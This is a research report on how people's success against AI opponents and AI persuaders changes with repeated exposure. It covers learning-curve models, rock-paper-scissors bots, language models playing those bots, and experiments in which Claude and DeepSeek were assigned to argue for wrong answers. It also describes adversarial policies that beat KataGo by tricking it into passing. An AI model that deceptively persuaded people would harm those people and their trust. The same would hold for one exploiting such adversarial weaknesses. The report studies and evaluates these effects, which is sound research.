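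Adding a difficulty term directly to a probability could push it above 100%, so the model works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 52% chance 0.08 and a 64% chance 0.58. The full model for person i facing question or deal j is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = aᵢ + Bᵢ·exp(−x/τᵢ) + dⱼ

where dⱼ is the difficulty and a and B are now in log-odds. To report a win rate, the analyst converts each person's curve back into probabilities before averaging them.

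If a late-starting group practised against other people first, as in the card-game example, the analyst can separate learning about the AI from learning the game by adding a second term, C·exp(−g/κ). Here g counts all rounds played against any opponent, C is the initial excess due to inexperience at the game, and κ is the time it takes to learn the game. B and τ then describe only learning about the AI, provided that playing other people teaches the game about as well as playing the AI does.

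### Two curves that agree for ten rounds

Researchers usually want to know the asymptote most, but a short experiment provides the least information about it. The following two curves are illustrative. Curve 1 has an asymptote of 55%, an initial excess of 10 points and a learning time of 10 rounds. Curve 2 has an asymptote of 40%, an initial excess of 24.5 points and a learning time of 35 rounds.

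| Round | AI's win rate, curve 1 | AI's win rate, curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 7 | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 58.9% |
| 30 | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 46.0% |
| 100 | 55.0% | 41.4% |

Over the first ten rounds, the curves are never more than half a point apart. Yet on curve 1 the AI has a lasting lead, while on curve 2 experienced people beat it easily. An experimenter with only ten rounds from each person would need tens of thousands of people to tell these curves apart reliably. At round 50 the gap is 9 points, so a few hundred people would be enough.

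The reason is that a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. When t is small compared with τ,

p(t) ≈ (a + B) − (B/τ)·t + (B/2τ²)·t²

The early rounds give a good estimate of the starting level, a + B, and a fair one of the slope, B/τ. But a large excess that disappears slowly can have the same slope as a small excess that disappears fast. Only the last term, which describes the bend in the curve, can separate them, and over a few rounds chance variation easily hides it. Partial pooling doesn't help here, because it shares information between people and nobody has played long enough to supply any. In a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with assumptions stated beforehand, the answer will mostly reflect those assumptions. Refitting the model with different assumptions is a quick way to check how much they affect the answer.

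Even with a long record, the estimates depend partly on which curve is fitted. Evans and colleagues fitted two curves to one person's practice on a motor task. The exponential curve put the person's eventual response time at 1.71 seconds, while the power curve put it at an implausible 0.11 seconds. Their estimates for the first attempt were also far apart, at 6.3 and 15.9 seconds. Straight lines do worse. Cochrane and Green draw lines through the first 50, 250 and 500 trials of a single learning curve. Each line gives a different speed of learning, and all three eventually predict more than 100% accuracy.

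Sadeghi and colleagues warn that if an effect is still changing when a software trial ends, the results can't be used directly as a measure of its long-term size. They usually recommend a longer trial, and where the change is gradual they suggest extrapolating from the estimated learning effects. For an AI opponent, a cautious analyst would report the win rate over the last rounds played, along with the range of asymptotes that fit the data about equally well. In the example above, that range includes both 40% and 55%, so ten rounds are too few to show whether the AI has a lasting advantage.

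### Testing the forecast on later sessions

An analyst can test an extrapolation by holding back the latest sessions. Suppose 100 people play five sessions of ten rounds each. The analyst fits each candidate model to the first three or four sessions and records its forecast for the fifth before looking at the result. Curves 1 and 2, for example, would predict average win rates of about 55% and 47% for the fifth session. With 1,000 rounds in that session, the margin of error would be about 3 points, or somewhat more because each person contributes ten rounds, so the data would probably favour one curve clearly.

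Holding back random rounds from throughout the experiment is a weaker test, because the model is fitted to the rounds on either side of each missing one and only has to fill in the gap. The criterion that Evans and colleagues used approximates leaving out one data point at a time, so it gives good evidence about the shape of the curve within the range they observed but weaker evidence about what happens beyond it. Donner and Hardy's piecewise model described past scores much better than a single power curve did, but on a random sample of 1,000 curves it reduced the error in predicting future scores by only about 4.5%.

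Researchers should also compare each forecast with a very simple one, such as assuming that the AI will win as often in the last session as in the one before. A complicated curve that predicts no better than this isn't a good basis for claims about the hundredth session. Each forecast should include a range, and if the results keep falling outside it, the range is too narrow.

A successful forecast tests the curve only over the period that the analyst held back. Among Lumosity users whose curves had more than one piece, the first piece typically lasted about 125 exercises, spread over two to three months. Donner and Hardy could not detect pieces shorter than 50 exercises, so they may have missed earlier changes. Still, a 50-round experiment on similar learners would have ended before most of the changes they found, and even a curve that perfectly predicted the experiment's fifth session would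 not have predicted those changes.

### What game theory's learning models add

The curves so far describe how the AI's win rate falls, but not what the players are doing. Behavioural game theory, the experimental study of how people play strategic games, has models of how players choose their moves. Each model scores every available move based on past rounds and then turns the scores into choices.

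In reinforcement learning, a move's score goes up mainly when the player uses it and it pays off. Fictitious play is based on beliefs instead: the player counts how often the opponent has made each move, assumes that those frequencies will continue and chooses the best reply. Against someone who has played Rock in six of ten rounds and Paper and Scissors in two each, that is Paper. Experience-weighted attraction combines these ideas, because a move earns credit both for what it won and, to a lesser degree, for what it would have won in rounds when the player chose something else. In the version that Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, describe, the probability of choosing move j is

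exp(λRⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λRₖ)

where Rⱼ is the move's score, the sum runs over all available moves, and λ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random. If it is very large, the player almost always picks the move with the highest score.

These models take the AI's moves as an input, so they can predict how people would learn against a different AI. A researcher could estimate the scores and λ from people's play against one AI, then simulate how fast the same people would learn to beat an AI that bluffs more often or one that adapts to its opponents. A fitted exponential curve can't predict either case, because its learning time applies only to the people and AI it was fitted to.

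The predictions are less certain to be right. Shachat and Swarthout estimated the parameters of two of these models, reinforcement learning and experience-weighted attraction, from games between people, then had other people play against computers that followed the models. The computers were better than people at detecting when an opponent strayed from equilibrium play, the mix of moves from which neither side can gain by deviating. But they adjusted so weakly that they earned no more than people did in the same role. Shachat and Swarthout also review earlier experiments that found the opposite pattern in people, who overlook small departures from optimal play but respond decisively once they notice a large one.

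A simulation based on these models would therefore tend to show people slowly reducing the AI's lead from the first round, whereas real players might make no progress for a while and then improve sharply. The models also do badly in repeated games where both sides can gain by co-operating, such as the prisoner's dilemma, so they may be unreliable for studying negotiation. They are most useful for simple competitive games with few moves, where experimenters can also measure directly how long people take to find a weakness.

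## How quickly people learn to beat a simple opponent

Rock-paper-scissors is about the simplest game in which researchers can watch people find an opponent's weakness. A player who picks moves at random wins, ties and loses a third of the rounds each on average, whatever the opponent does. Random play is safe, but it gives up any chance of exploiting a predictable opponent. When experimenters program a predictable opponent, they can easily calculate the best reply and its win rate. More complex games rarely offer such an exact standard for judging how well people have learned.

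Two experiments use this standard. Brockbank and Vul (2021) reported one in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*. Both appear in Brockbank's (2023) dissertation, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions*, and in a journal article, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024). In each experiment, students played 300 rounds against a single program, or bot, without knowing what their opponent was. After every round they saw both moves and the running score. A win earned 3 points, a tie earned none and a loss took away 1.

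### Opponents with a fixed habit

In the first experiment, 217 students each faced one of seven bots that played in a fixed pattern. The bot followed its pattern in 90% of rounds and played each of the other two moves in 5%, so a player who knew the pattern could win 90% of the time.

| What the bot's next move depended on | Bots | People's average win rate | When people began to win |
|---|---|---|---|
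| One earlier move, either its own or the person's | 4 | 59.1% to 66.5% | Early in the game |
| Its own last move and the last result | 2 | 39.7% and 41.3% | In the last 100 rounds |
| Its own last two moves and the last result | 1 | 34.1% | Never |

One of the four simplest bots usually played whatever would beat its own last move, so it cycled from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. People won 66.5% of rounds against it. Another usually copied the person's last move, so a player could beat it by always choosing the move that beats their own last one. Brockbank left out a bot that would have lost to anyone who kept playing the same move, because beating it wouldn't show that a person had noticed its habit.

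Even against the simplest bots, people achieved only about half of the possible improvement on chance. This average probably combines very different players. Brockbank's standard errors imply that individual win rates against the cycling bot had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If everyone had learned equally fast and well, luck alone would have produced one of about 3 points. Some players must have found the bot's habit much sooner than others, and some may never have found it.

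The two bots of middling complexity responded to the last result. One repeated its move after a win, switched after a loss to the move that beats its last one, and switched after a tie to the move that loses to its last one. Brockbank divided the 300 rounds into ten equal blocks and found that people began to exploit these bots only in the last 100 rounds. Even then, they won reliably only in rounds that followed a tie, so they had learned one part of a three-part rule. An experimenter who stopped at round 200 might have concluded that people couldn't beat these bots.

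The last bot's pattern had nine parts, one for each combination of the last result and the bot's last change of move (up, down or none). People's win rate averaged 34.1%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so they probably beat chance by no more than about 2 points over the whole game, although they could have beaten it by nearly 57.

### Opponents that look for the player's habits

In the second experiment, eight other bots each tracked one kind of pattern in the player's moves, used it to predict the next move and played whatever would beat the predicted move. The two simplest bots kept three counts, such as how often the player had gone up, gone down or repeated a move. Three others kept nine counts, and the three most complex kept 27, for example one for each possible move after each pair of previous moves. The results cover 192 students, with 20 to 28 facing each bot.

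Brockbank and Vul found that most people beat the three-count bots, with 17 of 21 players finishing ahead of one and 22 of 26 ahead of the other. People also beat one of the nine-count bots and roughly broke even with the other two. All three 27-count bots beat people on average, and against the two most successful, only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 players tied or finished ahead. Average margins ranged from about 50 wins in people's favour to about 50 in the bot's.

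People could beat a bot that was tracking their moves because simple counts change slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a player has gone up 40 times, repeated a move 30 times and gone down 20 times. If the player's last move was Rock, the bot predicts Paper and plays Scissors. A player who keeps choosing Rock then wins ten rounds in a row before the count of repeats catches up. A 27-count bot spreads the same history over many more counts, so these runs end sooner and are harder to notice.

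The bots were most successful at exploiting the habits that people had shown most strongly when playing one another in an earlier experiment (the correlation across the eight habits was 0.96). An AI trained on human play could therefore start with a lead that doesn't come from being unfamiliar, and that people may not be able to remove by getting to know it. Brockbank and Vul's bots had no such training. They started with empty counts, so they should have been weakest in the first rounds, which is the opposite of a novelty effect. The final margins combine what the bot learned about the person with what the person learned about the bot, so they can't be used to separate the two.

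### Which algorithms people can exploit

Researchers have tested people against programmed strategies in other simple games since the 1960s. Shachat and Swarthout review several of these experiments, including one by Fox (1972) in which the computer chose between two moves in a fixed 60–40 ratio, which was not its best mix. People chose the best reply slightly more than half the time at first, and 75% of the time by the end of 200 rounds. In their own 2004 study, Shachat and Swarthout varied how far the computer strayed from its equilibrium mix, in which it would play one move two-thirds of the time. People started moving towards the best reply only when the computer deviated by more than 15%, and many of them then played that reply every time.

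People can also exploit some algorithms that learn. Messick (1967) had people play against fictitious play, which chooses its moves using counts of the opponent's past moves. The players earned substantially more than they could have guaranteed against a perfect opponent, and more still when the algorithm remembered only five rounds. In Coricelli's experiments (2001), people won more often against fictitious play than against other people. Spiliopoulos (2008) tested versions with different memory lengths, pattern detection and some random play, and people could generally exploit those too. Fictitious play has much the same weakness as the three-count bots, because its replies come in predictable runs.

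Algorithms that choose their moves by probability are harder for people to exploit. Shachat and Swarthout found this with the two they tested themselves, reinforcement learning and experience-weighted attraction. They had pairs of people play each other for 23 rounds, then secretly replaced each person's opponent with a computer. The computers' moves were shown only after both people had chosen, so the timing didn't reveal the switch. In most conditions, people's mix of moves didn't differ significantly between human and algorithm opponents. In two of the six comparisons, the algorithm earned less than people did in the same role, which the researchers attribute mainly to its weak responses to its opponents' play.

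### People and language models against the same bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Brockbank and Vul's human players with four large language models (LLMs). Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 bots in late 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-habit bots and approached the best possible win rate sooner. Once win rates levelled off, people won about as often as these three models. OpenAI's smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long record of moves.

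Final win rates can't have been similar against every bot. Wang and colleagues describe people's overall results against the three most complex fixed-habit bots as close to random, while the three stronger models did clearly better against two of those bots. Neither people nor models managed to exploit the bot with the nine-part habit. People won less than a third of rounds against the two most difficult adaptive bots, and the stronger models won only slightly more than a third.

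Some of the models' speed may come from better access to the evidence. Before every move, a model received a complete record of the game and was told to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw only the latest result and the score, and had to remember the rest. The test of how quickly each can spot a pattern would be fairer if people saw the same record. The models also played only the bots, so the experiment does not show how models and people would do against each other.

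To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predict each player's moves. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs count how often each move follows the opponent's previous move, and the GPT-5.1 program uses the previous two moves. The researchers, who all worked for Google at the time, conclude that the stronger models win more because they keep a more detailed model of the opponent.

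Wang and colleagues present these programs as hypotheses, and the one for people should be interpreted with particular care. People easily beat the cycling bot, even though simple move counts can't reveal its habit because it plays each move equally often. The human program also has a second component, which records which replies have worked after each combination of the two players' last moves. People may therefore learn what works without understanding much about what the opponent is doing. Wang and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters to all the human players, who probably differed widely in how much they learned.

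In an earlier comparison, whether people or models did better depended on the bot they played. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, against two bots that responded to the last result. One bot repeated its move after a win and went up after a loss. The models finished 4.5 wins ahead of it on average, compared with 2.0 for people. The other bot went down after a win and repeated its move after a loss. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of it, while the models finished 6.4 behind. The two rules are about equally complex, so complexity alone does not determine whether people or models will find a bot's pattern.

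### Three explanations for a flat curve

If people's win rate against an AI has not improved after 200 rounds, the AI may have no weakness to exploit, its pattern may be too complex for them to detect, or they may need more time. All three would produce the same flat curve, but only the first would mean that human learning could not reduce the AI's advantage.

Brockbank's fixed-habit bots help to separate these explanations because every one of them was beatable. Against the two bots that responded to the last result, people began to win after round 200, so lack of time was at least part of the problem. For the bot with the nine-part habit, 300 rounds are too few to tell whether the problem was complexity or time. If its nine situations came up equally often, each player saw each one about 33 times. With the three-part habits, players had seen each situation about 67 times by round 200, when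 they were just starting to win. If people need that many examples of each situation, they would need about 600 rounds to start beating the nine-part bot. This is a rough extrapolation, but a longer game could test it.

Brockbank and Vul also suggest testing people with the bot's strategy displayed throughout the game. If people then won easily, the difficulty would be finding or remembering the pattern. If they still failed, it would be working out the right reply quickly enough.

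A lack of effort could also keep the curve flat. In the experiment with adaptive bots, players' answers to three questions about attention and motivation did not differ significantly from one bot to another. This makes it less likely that people gave up against the harder bots, but it does not show how hard they tried overall. In the first experiment, players averaged 2.3 seconds per round (691 seconds for 300 rounds), which left little time to think about a nine-part habit.

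The first explanation is much harder to rule out when an AI's weaknesses are unknown. Nobody can then calculate a perfect learner's win rate in advance, so if people's learning curve is flat, researchers also need to search separately for a winning counter-strategy.

### From three moves to bluffing and language

The number of rounds people need in rock-paper-scissors doesn't apply to poker, because poker players learn much less per round. Rock-paper-scissors players see their opponent's move every time, while poker players usually find out whether a bet was a bluff only by calling it. If an AI makes a large final bet in one hand out of 20 and its opponent calls half of those bets, the opponent gets only 7 or 8 chances in 300 hands to learn whether the AI was bluffing.

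In persuasion, people may never learn whether the AI was right, and each round takes much longer. Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors took less than 12 minutes on average, but 300 five-minute conversations would take 25 hours, and few experiments will give people that much exposure to an AI persuader.

On the other hand, people bring more relevant knowledge to a conversation than to a sequence of three moves. In another part of Brockbank's dissertation, people working with an artificial partner on a physical task systematically corrected for the partner's mistaken understanding of it. He concludes that the complexity of the model people form of someone else depends heavily on context. If a negotiating AI always gives way just before a deadline, people might notice after two or three deals because they know why a person would do the same, but an equally regular habit in its choice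 of words could go unnoticed for years.

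## Whether AI persuasion weakens with repeated exposure

A person talking to a persuasive AI has to learn how far to trust it, which is vaguer than learning a bot's habit in rock-paper-scissors, where a player soon sees that the discovery works. The quiz experiment of Liu and colleagues gave people some time to learn this, because each participant dealt with the same persuader on ten questions in a row. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment. A later version of the paper, with Liu as first author, added a second experiment and a closer analysis of why the AI's lead shrank.

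### Ten questions with one persuader

In February 2025, 1,242 people in the United States took part in an online experiment, some as persuaders and the rest as quiz takers. The platform randomly assigned about a fifth of the quiz takers to work alone, two-fifths to chat with a human persuader and two-fifths to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every question had two possible answers. Some questions tested general knowledge, and others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

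For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. For forecasts, the answer that continued the recent trend counted as correct. The persuader and quiz taker then chatted for two to three minutes, and both could earn a bonus. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, but they learned the correct answers only after the quiz.

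| Compliance rate | Claude | Paid humans | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |
| Persuader argues for the correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| Persuader argues for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

These rates include people who would have given the same answer anyway. Since the direction of persuasion was random, a persuader with no influence would still average 50%, so Claude's influence added about 17.5 points and the humans' about 10. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of answers right. Claude raised that to 82.4% when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for an incorrect one, compared with 78.0% and 62.4% for human persuaders.

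Schoenegger and colleagues then fitted a straight line to compliance across the ten questions. Human persuaders stayed near 10 points above the 50% baseline, while Claude fell from roughly 23 points above it to 14. Claude's lead therefore shrank by about 1 point with each further question, from about 13 points to about 4. The researchers describe the lead as narrowing slightly with each question, but it shrank by more than two-thirds in about half an hour. Claude's own persuasive effect fell by a smaller proportion, about 40%.

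This analysis was exploratory and covered a single sitting. With about 350 quiz takers in each group, Claude's lead on any one question has a margin of error of about 7 points, so we can't tell from the data whether the decline was steady or happened mostly at the start. A lead that levels off at 3 points fits the data about as well as one that keeps falling until the humans are ahead.

Tiredness is an unlikely cause, because the people who faced human persuaders took the same quiz and showed no decline. That comparison is imperfect, though, because the human persuaders may have improved enough over ten questions to hide growing resistance among their targets. If so, part of Claude's decline comes from people getting harder to persuade in general, and only the rest from their learning about Claude.

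The second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and included questions about investing and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek beat human persuaders when it argued for wrong answers but not when it argued for correct ones. It lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when arguing for wrong answers and raised it by 8.3 when arguing for correct ones, compared with 15.1 and 12.2 for Claude. The second experiment had no human persuaders, so DeepSeek was compared with those from the first. Differences in the participants or the questions could therefore explain some of the result, and the same problem would affect any comparison of trends across the quiz.

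### Three explanations for the decline

Claude may have become less persuasive because the novelty of an AI persuader faded, because its style became repetitive, or because quiz takers noticed that it was often wrong. Fading novelty and a repetitive style should weaken both true and false arguments. Distrust could also weaken both, but it should weaken false arguments more, because people have their own reasons to object to them.

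In the revised analysis, compliance with Claude's deceptive arguments fell significantly over the quiz, while compliance with its truthful ones stayed stable. Since Claude's arguments were deceptive on about half the questions, an overall decline of 1 percentage point per question implies a decline of about 2 points per question when it was deceptive. By this rough estimate, Claude's success rate at misleading people fell from about 55% to 37%, close to the human average of 35%.

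This pattern supports distrust as the explanation, but the stable rate for truthful arguments is weaker evidence than it seems. People would have answered most of those questions correctly without Claude, which raised their accuracy by only about 12 points. If two-fifths of that influence had faded, compliance would have dropped by 5 points over the whole quiz, and an experiment of this size could miss that.

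Schoenegger and colleagues also found that people who had resisted one of Claude's deceptive arguments complied much less afterwards. They may have noticed the deception and stopped trusting Claude. But people who catch a deception are also likely to be better informed or more sceptical, and would have complied less anyway. If half the quiz takers accepted 70% of deceptive arguments, the other half accepted 20%, and nobody learned anything, people who resisted the first deceptive argument would accept 34% of later ones, and people who fell for it would accept 59%. These numbers are illustrative, but they roughly match the average and the spread of compliance in Claude's group, after allowing for chance.

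Selection probably isn't the whole explanation. The same calculation gives a gap of about 14 points for human persuaders, even though their targets differed less from one another, but the researchers did not observe such an effect with humans. Some of the effect may therefore come from people learning about Claude, but how much can be attributed to learning depends on how well the analysis adjusts for each person's general resistance to persuasion.

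The existing data allow a cleaner test that doesn't require identifying who noticed the deception. Because the instructions to the persuader were random, about a fifth of quiz takers met four or five deceptive arguments in the first five questions, and another fifth met one or none. If the people who met more deception complied less with Claude in the second half of the quiz, the deception must have caused the difference.

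### Evidence from advisers with a known record

Jones and colleagues varied the AI's reliability directly and showed that distrust alone can make it much less persuasive. In their third experiment, 420 students answered five questions with an AI adviser. On the last question, the adviser always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure about (95% confident on average). Among students who had seen the correct answers along the way, the adviser persuaded 67% if it had been right every time before and 21% if it had been wrong every time.

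Some students received only a one-line hint naming an answer. They too followed the last hint more often when the earlier hints had been right (25%) than when those had been wrong (6%). A one-line hint has very little style to tire of, so people can learn to discount a source without learning anything about how it argues.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The reliable AI persuaded 38% and the unreliable one 48%. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, persuasion did not change systematically across the conversations. If the novelty of an AI adviser wore off by itself, persuasion should have declined there. This is only weak evidence against fading novelty, because an experiment with 128 students and five short conversations could not have detected a decline of 1 point per conversation.

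By contrast, quiz takers seem to have learned without feedback, perhaps because their questions were different. Anyone who knows that vampire bats drink blood will notice when Claude argues that they eat only insects. Jones and colleagues used reasoning problems that misled people's intuitions, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right. Students' confidence in their own answers was therefore a poor guide to whether the adviser was wrong. Students without feedback did rate the unreliable adviser as wrong more often than the reliable one, but this didn't stop them from following its advice.

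An explanation based on distrust also has to account for why the human persuaders, who argued for wrong answers just as often as Claude, did not become less persuasive. People may hold a bad record against an AI more than against a person. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%), and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. If a bad record also hurts an AI more, arguing for wrong answers would have reduced Claude's persuasiveness more than the humans'.

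Claude's confidence may be part of the reason. In the revised analysis of the quiz, its frequent use of words like "definitely" statistically accounted for part of its advantage. Schoenegger and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident speakers seemed more credible at first, but could lose that benefit once listeners learned the speakers were wrong. If the same is true of Claude, its certainty would help persuade people at first but make each error they notice more damaging to its credibility.

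### Groups that would separate the explanations

A new experiment could test the three explanations by varying one thing at a time between groups. All groups would use the same underlying model, and a baseline group would repeat the original quiz, with true and false arguments in random order.

| Change from the baseline | If novelty fades | If the style becomes repetitive | If people learn to distrust the AI |
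|---|---|---|---|
| The AI argues only for correct answers | Compliance still falls | Compliance still falls | Compliance holds steady |
| The AI's wording and structure vary from question to question | Compliance still falls | Compliance holds steady | Compliance still falls |
| The same AI returns at question six as a "new partner" | No recovery | No recovery | At least a partial recovery |

Each explanation predicts a different column. If more than one applies, the declines will be smaller than in the baseline group but won't disappear, and their sizes will roughly indicate how much each explanation contributes. The "new partner" test is the least certain of the three, because people might transfer their distrust to any partner that sounds like an AI.

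The experimenter would need to check that the varied style is as persuasive as the original at first contact. Otherwise, a difference in initial persuasiveness could be mistaken for a difference in how much persuasion weakens with exposure. The questions should also be harder. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest aiming for about 50% accuracy among people who work alone, which leaves equal room to move answers in either direction. Harder questions matter most for the AI that only tells the truth, since a decline is hard to see when nearly everyone complies.

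An experiment could stagger exposure by adding a late group that answers five questions with human persuaders before switching to the AI at question six. If persuasion declined at the same rate as in the original quiz, five questions of exposure would reduce it by about 5 points, and the experiment would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Giving some participants a week's break before the second half would also show whether the effect lasts beyond one sitting.

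### Coaching the rival persuader

The AI also kept its lead over elite debaters after coaching meant to remove it, but the coaching gave experience to the debaters rather than to the people being persuaded. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), another version of their paper on debaters, describes how 43 of the 56 debaters returned for coaching after losing to the AI. A tool let them talk to the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each earlier conversation had shifted the other person's attitude, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

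After two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.

Coaching the human persuaders tests whether the human benchmark was too low. It does not test for a novelty effect, because the people the AI was trying to persuade had no more experience of it than before, and so no more chance to learn when to resist it.

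The experiments contain some information about experienced targets, because many participants came back for several conversations, each on a different issue within a study. The main statistical model adjusts for the number of earlier conversations, but it applies the same adjustment to every kind of persuader. This removes any general drift in people's answers but cannot show whether the AI's lead shrinks with experience. Since the data are public, other researchers could test this by letting the lead vary with the number of earlier conversations and counting conversations with an AI separately. People who return may differ from those who don't, so the fairest test would compare earlier and later conversations by the same people.

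The AI's advantage may decline less here than in the quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to the amount of information it supplied. When they limited it to messages of human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters. It also used fewer words expressing total certainty than the humans did, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its lead. People could therefore get used to its manner and still be persuaded by the amount of information it gives.

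People would also have trouble learning that the persuader was unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A policy debate gives people fewer chances than a quiz to notice an error, and nobody announces the correct answer at the end. Still, these are inferences from first or early conversations, and people may react differently the thirtieth time they hear the same long list of statistics.

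### Two meanings of "durable"

AI's lasting advantage over human persuaders is easy to confuse with the lasting effect of a single conversation, because researchers must measure the same people more than once to study either.

E(k, d) is the change in attitude that a conversation with an AI produces in someone who has had k earlier conversations with the same AI, measured d days afterwards. A follow-up survey increases d with k fixed, while a repeated-exposure experiment increases k and measures the change immediately after each conversation (d = 0). The durable advantage D is E(k, 0) for the AI minus the same quantity for a human persuader, when k is large.

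In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues increased d in their follow-up survey of 2,782 participants from the three attitude experiments.

| Effect on attitudes, in points | Immediately | Five to ten months later | Interval for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

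The AI's effect shrank by about 85%, but it faded no faster than the humans' effect, and the AI's lead was still detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this survey by publishing its plan in advance. Their conclusion held when they adjusted for differences between people who returned and people who didn't. In a separate experiment on charity donations, the AI had raised far more than professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

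This survey cannot show what a second conversation would do. Schoenegger and colleagues did not measure how long the people Claude misled in the quiz went on believing the wrong answers, and we cannot tell from its falling success.

Both quantities matter for predicting the influence of an AI that someone talks to regularly. Suppose an AI shifts a person's attitude by 5 points in each weekly conversation, and a fifth of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. If every conversation remains as effective as the first, the total approaches 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 points. If familiarity reduces the effect of each conversation to 1 point, the total settles at 5 points. So an AI could have a large influence through repetition even if little of each conversation's effect remains after a year, provided people don't become resistant to it.

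### Four weeks with the same AI

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a step towards measuring repeated influence over weeks. It describes a public dataset of conversations between 770 Italian adults and four AI models, collected in spring 2025. Each person discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with a randomly assigned model, keeping the same model and topic for four weekly sessions. Each session had ten turns, each made up of a message from the person and a reply from the model.

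Before each session, participants completed a questionnaire on their trust in language models. After each session, they rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original view. They also rated how human the AI seemed and said how they would split a hypothetical 100 euros between themselves and a relevant charity. Researchers can use these records to test whether reported opinion change falls from week to week, whether trust falls with it, and whether the pattern is the same for all four models. They can also use the full transcripts to check whether people whose AI repeats itself more report less change.

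The dataset cannot show whether an AI's advantage over humans lasts, because it has no human persuaders. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in the person's first message, keep to about 100 words and never allow a change of subject, but they had no assigned position to argue for. On-screen cards encouraged people to challenge the AI by asking for details, offering counter-arguments or questioning its certainty, which may have made them more resistant than ordinary users from the start.

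Even a clear fall in reported opinion change would be hard to interpret. Someone the AI convinced in the first week has less left to change in the fourth, so a very successful persuader could produce the same downward trend as one that people have learned to resist. The model may also run out of new arguments on a single topic. The study had no randomly chosen group of newcomers to compare with people in their fourth week. The 770 people are 29% of those who registered, because Carrillo and colleagues kept only participants who completed every session and passed their quality checks.

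A follow-up study could keep the weekly schedule and change three things. It could use a new topic each week, so that people persuaded in one week can still be persuaded in the next. It could start a new random group every week, to supply the newcomers the original study lacked. It could also assign some participants to meet a human persuader four times, to test whether familiarity reduces the AI's persuasiveness more than a person's.

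## Frozen AI policies and the search for weaknesses

A study that runs for weeks can measure the effect of familiarity only if the AI behaves the same way in the last week as in the first. Experimenters can ensure this by freezing the AI for the whole evaluation. Because a frozen AI doesn't change, researchers can also search it for weaknesses that ordinary participants may miss.

### What has to stay the same

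| Layer | What the experimenter fixes | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact trained network | The developer replaces the model behind a familiar name |
| Prompt | The instructions and any text that software adds to them | The software inserts the date or the player's past results |
| Sampling settings | How random the AI's choices are | A default value changes |
| Tools and added rules | Web search, scripted moves, filters | A web search returns new pages |
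| Search budget | How much the AI computes before each move | A busy server cuts the time per move |
| Stored memory | Transcripts, notes and counts from earlier play | The system saves them from one session to the next |

An AI can become a different opponent even when its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, stay the same. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. When KataGo used no search, their program won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers then added one rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. With KataGo's weights unchanged, their program lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

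An opponent's win rate can also depend heavily on the AI's search budget. Go programs measure search in visits, roughly the number of future positions they examine before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained an opponent that won 81% of games against one version of KataGo when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

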